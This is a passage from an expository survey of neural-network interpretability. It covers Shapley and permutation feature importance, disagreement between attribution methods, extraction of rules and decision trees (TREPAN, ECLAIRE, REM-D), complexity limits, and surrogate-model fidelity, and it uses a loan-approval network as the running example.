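In the simulation, the measures based on conditional values and on retraining all agreed on the ranking. They also gave correlated inputs less importance than their weights would suggest, because each input can partly replace the other. If two inputs were exact copies, only removing both together would show that they matter. Fisher and colleagues' objection that the comparison involves a second model also applies to retraining. The title of the 2021 version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, written with Zhou, states that variable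 importance requires at least one more model.

The choice of measure also matters on real data. In a random forest predicting hourly bicycle rentals, temperature seemed important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when the forest was retrained on the shuffled data.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) renew the argument in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They propose a conditional form of model reliance, a restricted design for ALE plots, and a method based on knockoffs, which are synthetic features that imitate the correlations of the real ones. Cynthia Rudin, one of the co-authors, helped to define model reliance originally.

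### True to the model or true to the data

Shapley values require the same choice, because we must decide how to fill in the features that are not yet known. Suppose the inputs are still two copies of z, but the network uses only the first, f = x₁, and we want to explain its output of 1 for the input (+1, +1). When neither input is known, the average output is 0.

Marginal values draw x₁ from its overall distribution even when x₂ is known, so knowing x₂ alone leaves the average output at 0, and x₂ receives no credit in either order. Conditional values draw x₁ from its distribution given x₂ = +1, where x₁ is always +1, so knowing x₂ alone raises the average output to 1. Whichever input comes first then gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each input receives 0.5, although the network's output does not depend on x₂.

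Three networks that make identical predictions on all real data show what is at stake:

| Network | Rise in error when x₁ is shuffled | Marginal Shapley sizes (x₁, x₂) | Conditional Shapley sizes (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 2 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| f = x₂ | 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Conditional values cannot distinguish the networks. Marginal values can, but only by running them on pairs that never occur.

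Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal values on causal grounds. They reason that dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input, and that intervening on one input doesn't change the others. The theory behind the SHAP software called for conditional values, while parts of the software used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the theory wrong and would keep the marginal values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland object that marginal values depend on the model's behaviour at points that never occur in real data, which can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

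Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the features to their averages one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the amount the prediction loses when the feature is set to the average. The result still illustrates their point that an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature that the model ignores.

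One argument for conditional values comes from a simulation based on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, in which the response to a drug depended on 40 of the genes. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so it may pick the wrong one. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 because it spread the credit over the group. This is useful to a biologist choosing which genes to test next, who cares more about which genes affect the response than about which ones the model uses.

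Conditional values may also reveal reliance on a feature that isn't an input. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without giving it body mass index, which still received credit because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. A regulator could use conditional values to look for the influence of race on a lender's network, though simply checking which inputs correlate with race would also work.

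Marginal values seem the better choice for finding out what a network computes. The choice matters in practice whenever a correlation between features may break, but matters little otherwise. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two databases' records of the same debt, and the first goes out of date. The network f = x₁ will fail and f = x₂ will not, and the lender could have foreseen this only from marginal values. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another option that credits a feature with its effects through other features, but the analyst has to know which features cause which.

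*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, claims that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. When x₁ and x₂ are both copies of z, a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for the network f = x₁ and x₂ first for f = x₂. A ranking that stays the same for both networks is therefore wrong for at least one of them, unless it ties the two features. This is a problem for anyone drawing conclusions about the data, but someone auditing a single network doesn't need the ranking to hold for another.

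### Objections to the Shapley value itself

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that the game-theoretic definition of importance has mathematical properties that people would not expect of an explanation, and that it doesn't suit the purposes for which people use it. They advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions is not a flaw if each suits its own purpose. The two positions overlap, since both require the analyst to decide what the number should measure.

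In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, where minimal means that removing any value would lose the guarantee. They found functions where irrelevant features have non-zero Shapley values and relevant ones have a value of exactly zero. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that, for Boolean functions of any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

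The dispute can be illustrated with a network that refuses any applicant who has high debt or a past default. Half of applicants have high debt, and half have a past default, independently of their debt. One applicant has high debt and no default. Her debt guarantees the refusal, so her clean record is irrelevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense. Her debt has a Shapley value of 3/8, and her clean record has a value of −1/8. The second value is negative because, if her debt were unknown, learning that she had no default would lower the chance of refusal from 3/4 to 1/2.

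One could object that −1/8 is a sensible value here, and that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva respond that nobody has given Shapley values a meaning that would keep them from misleading people, and that advocates had promised a value of zero for features without influence. Their argument is somewhat persuasive for single predictions, especially when a feature that decides the outcome scores zero. It is less persuasive for global rankings, because the default record does decide the outcome for other applicants. Also, when inputs are independent, the network ignores any feature whose Shapley value is zero at every possible input.

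### Why a positive score need not mean "more is higher"

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, a positive attribution does not reliably mean that raising the feature would raise the output, although people often read it that way.

The sign of an input's SHAP value doesn't always show whether a small increase in that input would raise or lower the output. Suppose a network has a single input x and outputs x whenever x is near 0. The SHAP value at x = 0 is the output there, which is 0, minus the average output over the data. That average depends on outputs for inputs far from 0. The SHAP value is negative if those outputs make the average positive, and positive if they make it negative, but a small increase in x raises the output in both cases.

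The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The method is *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the output minus the average output on some baseline data, and *linear*, meaning that in a model that sums one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a reference input to the actual one.
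2. The baseline data include values of the feature outside the small range that the analyst is asking about.
3. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually qualify.

Now choose any two behaviours within the range, for example rising and falling. An analyst who sees only the attributions has to decide which one the model has. For every decision rule,

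P(correct | rising) + P(correct | falling) ≤ 1

where each probability is for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than a coin. The proof constructs two models with opposite behaviour in the range and adjusts them elsewhere until their attributions match.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than on the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could show in which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

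Despite the theorem, attributions identify linear models correctly, and the gradient is reliable for a small enough change. The analyst can also change the feature and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a network whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The lender's regulator would do better to vary the postcode than to infer its effect from a SHAP value.

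The theorem applies to attributions at a single input, not to averages over a dataset. But the usual average uses absolute values, which discard the sign, so it cannot restore a direction missing from the individual attributions.

### What an average hides

With independent inputs, the network that computes x₁x₂ and one that computes (x₁ + x₂)/2 have the same mean absolute SHAP values, 0.5 for each input. In the second network, raising x₁ always raises the output. SHAP divides an interaction equally among the features involved, so readers can't tell from the ranking that the inputs interact in the first network, or that x₁ has opposite effects in two halves of the data.

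An average can also hide a feature that matters only for a small group. Suppose postcode contributes 0.9 to the refusal score for 2% of applicants and 0 for the rest, while debt contributes 0.1 for everyone. The mean absolute contribution is 0.018 for postcode and 0.1 for debt, so postcode looks minor even though it dominates the decision for that 2%.

*GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the data in which different explanations agree. It attributes disagreement to how methods fill in missing features and how they count interactions. Splitting the data can remove the disagreement over interactions. For instance, the product network is f = x₂ for samples with x₁ = +1 and f = −x₂ for the others. But correlated features can cause disagreement even in a model without interactions, and splitting the data won't determine whether a copy of a feature should get credit when the model ignores it.

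### Noise and significance tests

A global SHAP ranking is also an estimate from a sample. If a feature's absolute SHAP values have a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean over 100 applicants has a standard error of 0.01, so features with means of 0.10 and 0.11 could easily swap ranks in another sample. Estimating each SHAP value from random subsets of features adds more noise.

The φ-table of Kim and colleagues adds standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values to a SHAP explanation, but these describe the coefficients of a linear model fitted to the network's outputs. They don't test whether the first feature in the ranking matters more than the second. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the method picks the top features by SHAP and then computes the p-values on the same sample without correcting for that selection.

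The table also shows which features have no clear direction of effect. On simulated data with known effects, 56% of the features selected by SHAP had no clear direction, and the table wrongly showed a direction for non-directional features about 7% of the time. Kim and colleagues then applied the table to random forests trained on seven real datasets. For bicycle rentals, the confidence intervals of 36% of the selected features included zero, and the linear model captured only 40% of the variation in the forest's outputs.

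The intervals were not always reliable. In a test with partly simulated data, they contained the reference coefficient at least 97% of the time on six of the datasets, but only 75% on California house prices. P-values can also mislead, because an analyst can run a trained network on all the available data, and with enough inputs almost any non-zero coefficient becomes statistically significant, however small.

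### When methods disagree

Because so many definitions are in use, analysts who try several methods often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

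Krishna and colleagues compared six methods for explaining single predictions (LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients) on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that they ranked the features in partly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but two gradient-based methods that scored pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

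Some of this disagreement is harmless. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, while SHAP compares the output with an average, so the two need not match. The problem is how people choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of such explanations, and when participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 67% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition will tend to pick the more plausible explanation, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

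The study's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners either use arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve disagreements. It appears to be based on 14 people who said they had encountered the problem at work, 12 of whom gave such answers. The other two proposed measuring fidelity.

Later work has found more sources of disagreement. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares different kinds of models that make the same predictions but receive different attributions, as the networks built on copies of z do. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines how the settings of a single method change its explanations of flood detection from radar images.

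*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them. That may make a network easier to work with, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are correct. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* warns that methods in close agreement can still be wrong together. For example, partial dependence and ALE both give flat curves for the network that multiplies its inputs, even though its output depends on those inputs.

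## Can a network be rewritten as rules or a decision tree?

A regulator can learn from importance scores that the lender's network relies on debt and job history, but not how it combines them. A rule such as "if debt is high and the applicant has defaulted before, refuse" shows how the network combines its inputs. Decision trees give the same information, because each path from the root to a leaf is a rule.

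If a network's inputs take only finitely many values, it can always be rewritten exactly, because a finite set of rules can cover every possible input (Craven, 1996, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*). But the exact set can be too long to read. For example, a network with a single hidden layer and one hidden unit per input can output 1 whenever an odd number of its yes-or-no inputs are on. Changing any input flips the output, so every correct rule has to mention all of them, and with 20 inputs an exact description takes 2¹⁹ = 524,288 rules. In practice, researchers look for a set of rules that is short enough to read and still matches the network on most inputs.

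### One unit as a rule

Suppose a unit in the lender's network has three yes-or-no inputs: high debt, a past default, and under two years in the job. Each has a weight of 2, the bias is −3, and the unit fires when the total is above 0. One yes gives 2 − 3 = −1, two give 1, and three give 3, so the unit fires exactly when at least two of the inputs are yes. This is an M-of-N rule, with M = 2 and N = 3.

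Expressing the same thing with plain conjunctions, which join conditions only by "and", takes three rules: debt and default, debt and short job, and default and short job. The number of rules grows quickly with more conditions. "At least 5 of 10" takes 252, one for each way of choosing five conditions from ten.

Units with unequal weights can also have compact rules. Craven describes a unit with five inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. He finds three conjunctions that make it fire: x₁, x₂ and x₃; x₁, x₂ and not x₅; and x₁, x₃ and not x₅. Together they are equivalent to "x₁, and at least two of x₂, x₃ and not x₅". The second conjunction, for example, makes the unit fire because 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, which is above zero, and the inputs it leaves open, x₃ and x₄, have weights of 4 and 0, so they cannot lower the total.

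Finding such rules for a whole network is harder. Each yes-or-no input feature can appear in a conjunction, appear negated or be absent, so n features allow 3ⁿ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features. According to Craven, one of the first methods, by Saito and Nakano in 1988, limited the length of the rules and considered only combinations that occurred in the training data. It tested each candidate on just two inputs, so it could accept rules that were too general.

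Later methods by Gallant and Thrun can prove that a rule holds. They fix the inputs that appear in the rule, let the others range over all their possible values, and compute how far each unit's activation can vary. If the output's computed range lies entirely on the same side of the decision threshold, the rule holds for every input it covers. Both methods treat the units in a layer as if they varied independently. This makes the computed ranges too wide, so the methods reject some true rules, though they never accept a false one.

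### Inside the network, or only its answers

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle sorted the early methods in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), and researchers still use their three categories:

- *Pedagogical* methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. They treat it as a teacher whose answers another model learns to reproduce.
- *Decompositional* methods extract rules for individual units or layers and then join them into rules for the whole network.
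- *Eclectic* methods combine the two.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) lists Thrun's method as pedagogical, although the method computes a range for every hidden unit. The paper also notes that eclectic methods, such as Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N algorithm, either assume a single hidden layer or need control over how the network is trained. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik combined rules written by experts with a network, trained it on problems from molecular biology, and extracted a revised set of rules that was nearly as accurate as the network. This approach is of little use to a regulator who receives a network that has already been trained.

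### Growing a tree from the network's answers

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced, is the best-known pedagogical method. Ordinary algorithms for learning trees run short of data near the bottom, because every split divides the examples again. TREPAN avoids this by generating new examples and using the network to label them. It works as follows:

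1. The network labels the training examples, and its labels replace the true ones.
2. TREPAN chooses which node to expand. For each candidate node n it computes reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach is the share of examples that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. It expands the node with the highest product.
3. If fewer than 1,000 training examples arrive at that node, TREPAN generates more. They must satisfy every condition on the path from the root, and the network labels them.
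4. TREPAN finds the best split on a single condition, then tries to turn it into a better M-of-N split. It adds one condition at a time, and either leaves M as it is or raises it by one.
5. A node remains a leaf once TREPAN is confident that the network gives nearly all examples there the same class. The whole tree stops growing at a size the analyst sets, which was 15 splits in the experiments.

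Suppose 40% of applicants reach one node, where the tree agrees with the network on 95% of them, and 10% reach another, where it agrees on 70%. The tree then disagrees with the network on 0.4 × 0.05 = 2% of all applicants at the first node and 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% at the second. TREPAN expands the second node first because it has more disagreements to remove, even though fewer applicants reach it.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets and compared its trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

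| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were small, with 9 to 12 splits on average. For protein-coding DNA, they had 10 splits, compared with 155 for C4.5's trees, though an M-of-N split takes longer to read than a split on one condition. The networks were small too, with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. On the promoter data, the tree matched the correct labels more often than it matched the network's predictions, so it was better as a classifier than as a description of the network.

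Like permutation importance, TREPAN can query the network on combinations of feature values that never occur together. Its generated examples satisfy the conditions on the path, but it otherwise draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data. Some splits may therefore reflect how the network treats unrealistic inputs, such as a patient recorded as both male and pregnant. The agreement figures don't have this flaw, because Craven and Shavlik measured them on real test examples.

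### Working back through the layers

DeepRED (2016) and its successor REM-D (2021) are decompositional methods for networks with several hidden layers. They start at the output. If the lender's network has two hidden layers, they first train a decision tree to predict the network's decision from the second layer's activations. This gives rules such as "if unit 3 is above 0.6 and unit 8 is below 0.2, refuse".

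Readers can't interpret such a rule without knowing what the two units respond to, so the method replaces each of its terms. It trains one tree to predict, from the first layer's activations, whether unit 3 is above 0.6, and another to predict whether unit 8 is below 0.2. If the first tree has four paths that predict its term is true and the second has five, the original rule becomes 4 × 5 = 20 rules, one for each pair of paths. The method then repeats this step to replace the first-layer terms with conditions on the inputs.

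This multiplication is why the methods take exponential time. A rule with six terms that can each hold in four ways becomes 4⁶ = 4,096 rules, and the next layer multiplies them again. It also makes the results erratic, because decision trees are sensitive to their training data and small differences between them multiply too. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran REM-D on five splits of one dataset, the number of rules averaged 3,337 with a standard deviation of 6,281.

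ECLAIRE replaces the whole "if" part of a rule at once. If a rule requires unit 3 to be above 0.6 and unit 8 to be below 0.2, ECLAIRE records whether each training example meets both conditions, then trains a single tree to predict that yes-or-no label from the network's inputs. If nine paths through the tree lead to "yes", the rule becomes nine rules. The counts for different rules are added, not multiplied, to give the total. ECLAIRE also translates each hidden layer's rules directly into rules about the inputs, so it doesn't stack one approximation on another and can process the layers in parallel.

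With C5.0, the successor to C4.5, as its tree learner, ECLAIRE's running time grows at most in proportion to

d × N³ × m

where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training examples and m the largest number of activations in any layer. Doubling the number of layers doubles this bound, while doubling the data multiplies it by eight.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested ECLAIRE on six tasks, using a 2016 laptop and limiting each run to six hours. The first was an artificial task based on the XOR function. Each example had ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and its class depended on whether exactly one of the first two rounded to 1. Two tasks, MB-ER and MB-HIST, used gene activity to predict subtypes of breast cancer. MAGIC and MiniBooNE were particle-physics datasets with 19,020 and 130,065 training examples, and the last task was to recognise the 26 letters. They compared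 ECLAIRE with methods including PedC5.0, a simple pedagogical method that labels the training data with the network and runs C5.0 on it. Each cell below gives the agreement with the network, the average number of rules and the running time.

| Task (units per hidden layer) | PedC5.0 | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (64, 32, 16) | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s | 88.2%, 3,337 rules, 116 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s |
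| MB-ER (128, 16) | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s | 92.3%, 1,573 rules, 155 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s |
| MB-HIST (128, 16) | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s | 89.4%, 71 rules, 129 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s |
| MAGIC (64, 32, 16) | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s | 81.1%, 3,617 rules, 356 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s |
| MiniBooNE (128, 64, 32, 16, 8) | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s | 87.3%, 1,183 rules, 2,981 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s |
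| Letters (128, 64) | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s | 4.0%, 13,144 rules, 1,577 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s |

An updated version of DeepRED came within a percentage point of REM-D's agreement on every task but always took longer. ECLAIRE is clearly better than both. Its speed advantage is very small on MiniBooNE, but there the researchers had to prune REM-D's rules drastically for REM-D to finish.

ECLAIRE compares less favorably with PedC5.0. Outside the XOR task, ECLAIRE's agreement is at most two points higher, and on letters it is nearly five points lower. PedC5.0 also produces far fewer rules and finishes much sooner. ECLAIRE overtook PedC5.0 on letters only when the researchers added the raw inputs as an extra layer, which raised ECLAIRE's agreement to 64.7% with 1,842 rules.

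Looking inside the network does help with XOR. Neither of the two relevant inputs predicts the class by itself, as with the network that multiplied x₁ by x₂. A tree learner picks one split at a time, so from the raw inputs it finds no useful first split and stops. The network's hidden units have already combined the two inputs, so a tree trained on their activations can split on the combination. It is unclear how often this matters outside artificial tasks, though results on the other five datasets suggest not very often.

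In MB-HIST, 91.3% of the samples belong to one class, so a single rule that always predicted that class would be more accurate than any of the extracted rule sets. ECLAIRE decides by majority vote among all the rules that an input satisfies. With the 1,485 rules for MiniBooNE, each with about six conditions, a person can read any one rule but will struggle to predict the vote.

Another way to get short rules is to train the network to have them. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) add a penalty to the training objective that pushes the network to use only a few inputs for each class. They then tabulate which combinations of these inputs produce the class and join the combinations with "or". The rules can be short, but the method can't be applied to a network that is already trained.

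### Soft trees and automata

Some researchers imitated the network with simple models other than if-then rules. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) used a tree in which each node sends the input right with probability σ(w·x + b) and left otherwise. The weights w cover all the input features, and each leaf holds fixed class probabilities. On MNIST, a tree with eight levels of splits reached about 94.5% accuracy when trained on the true labels and 96.8% when trained on the outputs of a network that was 99.2% accurate. Such a tree is only partly readable, because a person following one path has to interpret eight sets of weights, each as large as the image.

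A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries an internal state along. Its natural counterpart is a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) builds one with L*, a classic learning algorithm. L* has the network classify chosen sequences and proposes an automaton that fits the results. To test the proposal, the method divides the network's internal states into a few regions, which gives a second, coarser automaton, and searches for a sequence on which the two automata give different answers. If the proposed automaton misclassifies that sequence, L* revises it. Otherwise the division was too coarse, and the method refines it.

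The search for disagreements also exposed errors in the networks. One network, trained to recognise a simple format for email addresses, accepted "25.net" even though it had made no mistakes on its training or test data.

### Graph networks and transformers

Most recent work on extracting rules from whole networks still uses small networks. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) translates networks into answer set programs, which are logic programs in which a rule can depend on the absence of evidence for something. It avoids DeepRED's multiplication by leaving the hidden units in the rules. One rule might derive the class from a condition on a hidden unit, and another might derive that condition from the inputs. The program's size therefore grows only in proportion to the network's, but the reader has to follow the reasoning through unnamed hidden units.

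Trieu and Son's test networks had ten inputs and one hidden layer of up to 128 units, for at most 1,537 weights and biases. On the XOR task from the ECLAIRE experiments, the best program was 94% accurate and its network 96.3%. With a third relevant input, the figures were 83.4% and 91.9%. Trieu and Son measure fidelity by comparing these accuracies, which is weaker than counting agreement input by input, since two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of inputs. The programs did help them find a smaller network that was just as accurate. Only a few of the 128 hidden units mattered much in the rules for the harder task, so they trained a new network with ten.

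Graph networks classify linked items, such as scientific papers connected by citations, using each item's features and those of its neighbours. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, first find, for each paper, a minimal set of words in it and its neighbours that guarantees the network's prediction. They then train a decision tree on statements such as "this word is in the minimal set, at a distance of one link". On Cora, a collection of 2,708 papers, the tree's 77 rules agreed with the network on 90.7% of test papers. LogicXGNN, an earlier method designed mainly for classifying whole graphs, reached 78.6% with 318 rules. On PubMed, a collection of 19,717 papers, the tree reached 99.9% with 31 rules, and LogicXGNN reached 69.7% with 153.

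These results are less impressive than they look. The network is small, with about 10,000 weights for Cora, and it has no nonlinear steps between its layers, so its class scores are a linear function of the words. The minimal sets also contain the words that guarantee the class the network predicted, so the tree gets a strong hint about the answer it is supposed to predict, and nobody can apply the rules to a new paper without running the network first.

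The method applied to the largest network so far describes the network's parts instead of its decisions. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of its attention layers and looked for rules that link words in the text to the latents, the entries in the autoencoders' dictionaries. Some rules make a prediction more likely, such as "English" when the text mentions a Canadian city and then "speaks". Others are exceptions that suppress a prediction, for instance when the city is Montreal, and a few depend on how many times a word occurs.

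About 100 rules of the first kind were enough to describe most latents well. But even in the first layer, over a quarter of latents had exceptions, which people can easily miss if they only look at texts that activate the latent. A hundred rules for each of thousands of latents would also be far too many to read, and even together they wouldn't specify what the model will write.

### What is hard in principle

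Even checking one rule can be difficult. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) compares decision trees, single threshold units and multi-layer networks, all with yes-or-no inputs. It examines how hard it is to tell whether certain feature values guarantee a decision, for example whether high debt and a past default guarantee a refusal whatever else is in the application. The time needed grows only polynomially with the model's size for a tree or a single unit, but the problem is coNP-complete for multi-layer networks. One accepted applicant with high debt and a past default refutes the rule, but no known algorithm can confirm every true rule in polynomial time. Finding the smallest set of values that guarantees a decision is harder still for networks, and hard even for trees.

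Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended this analysis to whole models. They call a set of features globally sufficient if its values determine the output for every input. Surprisingly, they found that for both trees and networks, finding the smallest such set is easier than finding the smallest sufficient set for a single decision.

A model has only one minimal globally sufficient set of features, which contains every feature that ever makes a difference to a decision. Suppose a lender's network never changes its decision when we change only the postcode, or when we change only the age. We can then change an applicant's postcode and afterwards her age without altering the decision, so we can leave both features out. A single decision, by contrast, can have many minimal sets of different sizes, and finding the smallest requires comparing them.

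The global problem remains coNP-complete for multi-layer networks but is easy for trees. Single threshold units differ from both because questions about one decision are easy but the global problem is hard. Suppose a unit has whole-number weights and fires when the total exceeds T. A feature with a weight of 1 makes a difference only if some selection of the other weights adds up to exactly T. Finding such a selection is the subset-sum problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

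So unless P = NP, no fast method can tell, for every possible network, whether it ever uses postcode. This limit concerns the worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. The subset-sum problem, for example, is difficult only when the weights are very large numbers. If they are small whole numbers, a simple algorithm solves it quickly by recording which totals are reachable.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, make the same point about NP-hard problems in general, many of which are solvable in practice. They report that the best solvers for one class, mixed-integer linear programs, have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. But if a search takes twice as long with each additional yes-or-no feature, a millionfold speed-up allows only 20 more features in the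 same time. Analyzing a large network therefore requires either some structure that a solver can exploit or a less demanding question.

A regulator may accept evidence that postcode rarely affects the network's decisions, rather than proof that it never does. The hardness results concern proof over every combination of inputs, including those that no applicant will ever have. Suppose that giving a real applicant a different postcode at random would flip the decision at least 1% of the time. The chance that 500 such trials all leave the decision unchanged is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Sampling like this can therefore show that the effect is rare, and it works on a network of any size.

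## If a simpler model agrees with the network, does it explain it?

Researchers usually judge an extracted tree or rule set by its fidelity, which the tables for TREPAN and ECLAIRE gave as "agreement". For a network f and a surrogate g that each output a class, fidelity is the probability that they agree on an input x from a stated distribution D:

fidelity = P(g(x) = f(x)), with x drawn from D

In practice, the analyst estimates a surrogate's fidelity as the share of sampled inputs on which it agrees with the network. Fidelity is defined relative to a distribution of inputs, because a surrogate that matches the network on 99% of last year's applicants may match it on far fewer of next year's.

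Suppose the lender's network and a decision tree agree on 9,500 of 10,000 applicants, a fidelity of 95%. The 500 disagreements could be scattered at random, or they could be all the self-employed applicants in the sample, whom the network refuses and the tree accepts. In that case, the tree's fidelity for self-employed applicants is zero, and a regulator who read the tree would not learn that the network refuses them all. Reporting fidelity separately for each group would reveal the mismatch, but only if someone thought to include that group.

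High fidelity can also mean very little when one answer is common. If the network accepts 95% of applicants, a surrogate that accepts everyone has a fidelity of 95%.

For numerical outputs, the usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the network's mean output. A perfect match gives 1, and a surrogate that always outputs the mean gives 0. An R² of 0.81 sounds close, but it leaves a typical error of √0.19 ≈ 0.44 standard deviations of the network's outputs.

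Even perfect fidelity doesn't show that the surrogate uses the same inputs as the network. For example, the networks that relied on different copies of z agreed on all real data.

### What the surrogate leaves out

A surrogate can closely match a network's outputs and still miss what makes the network more accurate than a simpler model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained networks to predict numbers, then fitted a linear surrogate to each network's outputs and, for comparison, a plain linear model directly to the data. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Measured against the real costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the plain linear model 0.78, and the surrogate 0.67.

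Some gap between the two linear models was inevitable, because no linear surrogate can have a lower squared error than a least-squares model on the data that model was fitted to. But this gap looks suspiciously large. If all the figures come from one sample and both linear fits are the best possible, then the gap, 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11, is the part of the network's own error, 0.13, that is linear in the inputs. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² to 0.98, which seems too good for medical costs, so the 0.67 needs checking before anyone relies on it.

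A second experiment supports the same point and avoids that problem. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only data from the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in that range and in the top 10%, with an R² of about 0.65 in both. But it predicted real prices less accurately than the network in the middle range and more accurately in the top 10%, where the network had no training data. In the bottom 10%, the R² between the surrogate and the network fell to 0.29.

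This undermines the idea that the surrogate shows what the network learned and simpler models missed. A linear surrogate can't show that, because if a network beats every linear model, its advantage must come from something nonlinear. This doesn't make the surrogate a worse description of the network, though, since a good imitation should copy the network's mistakes too.

### Scoring school essays

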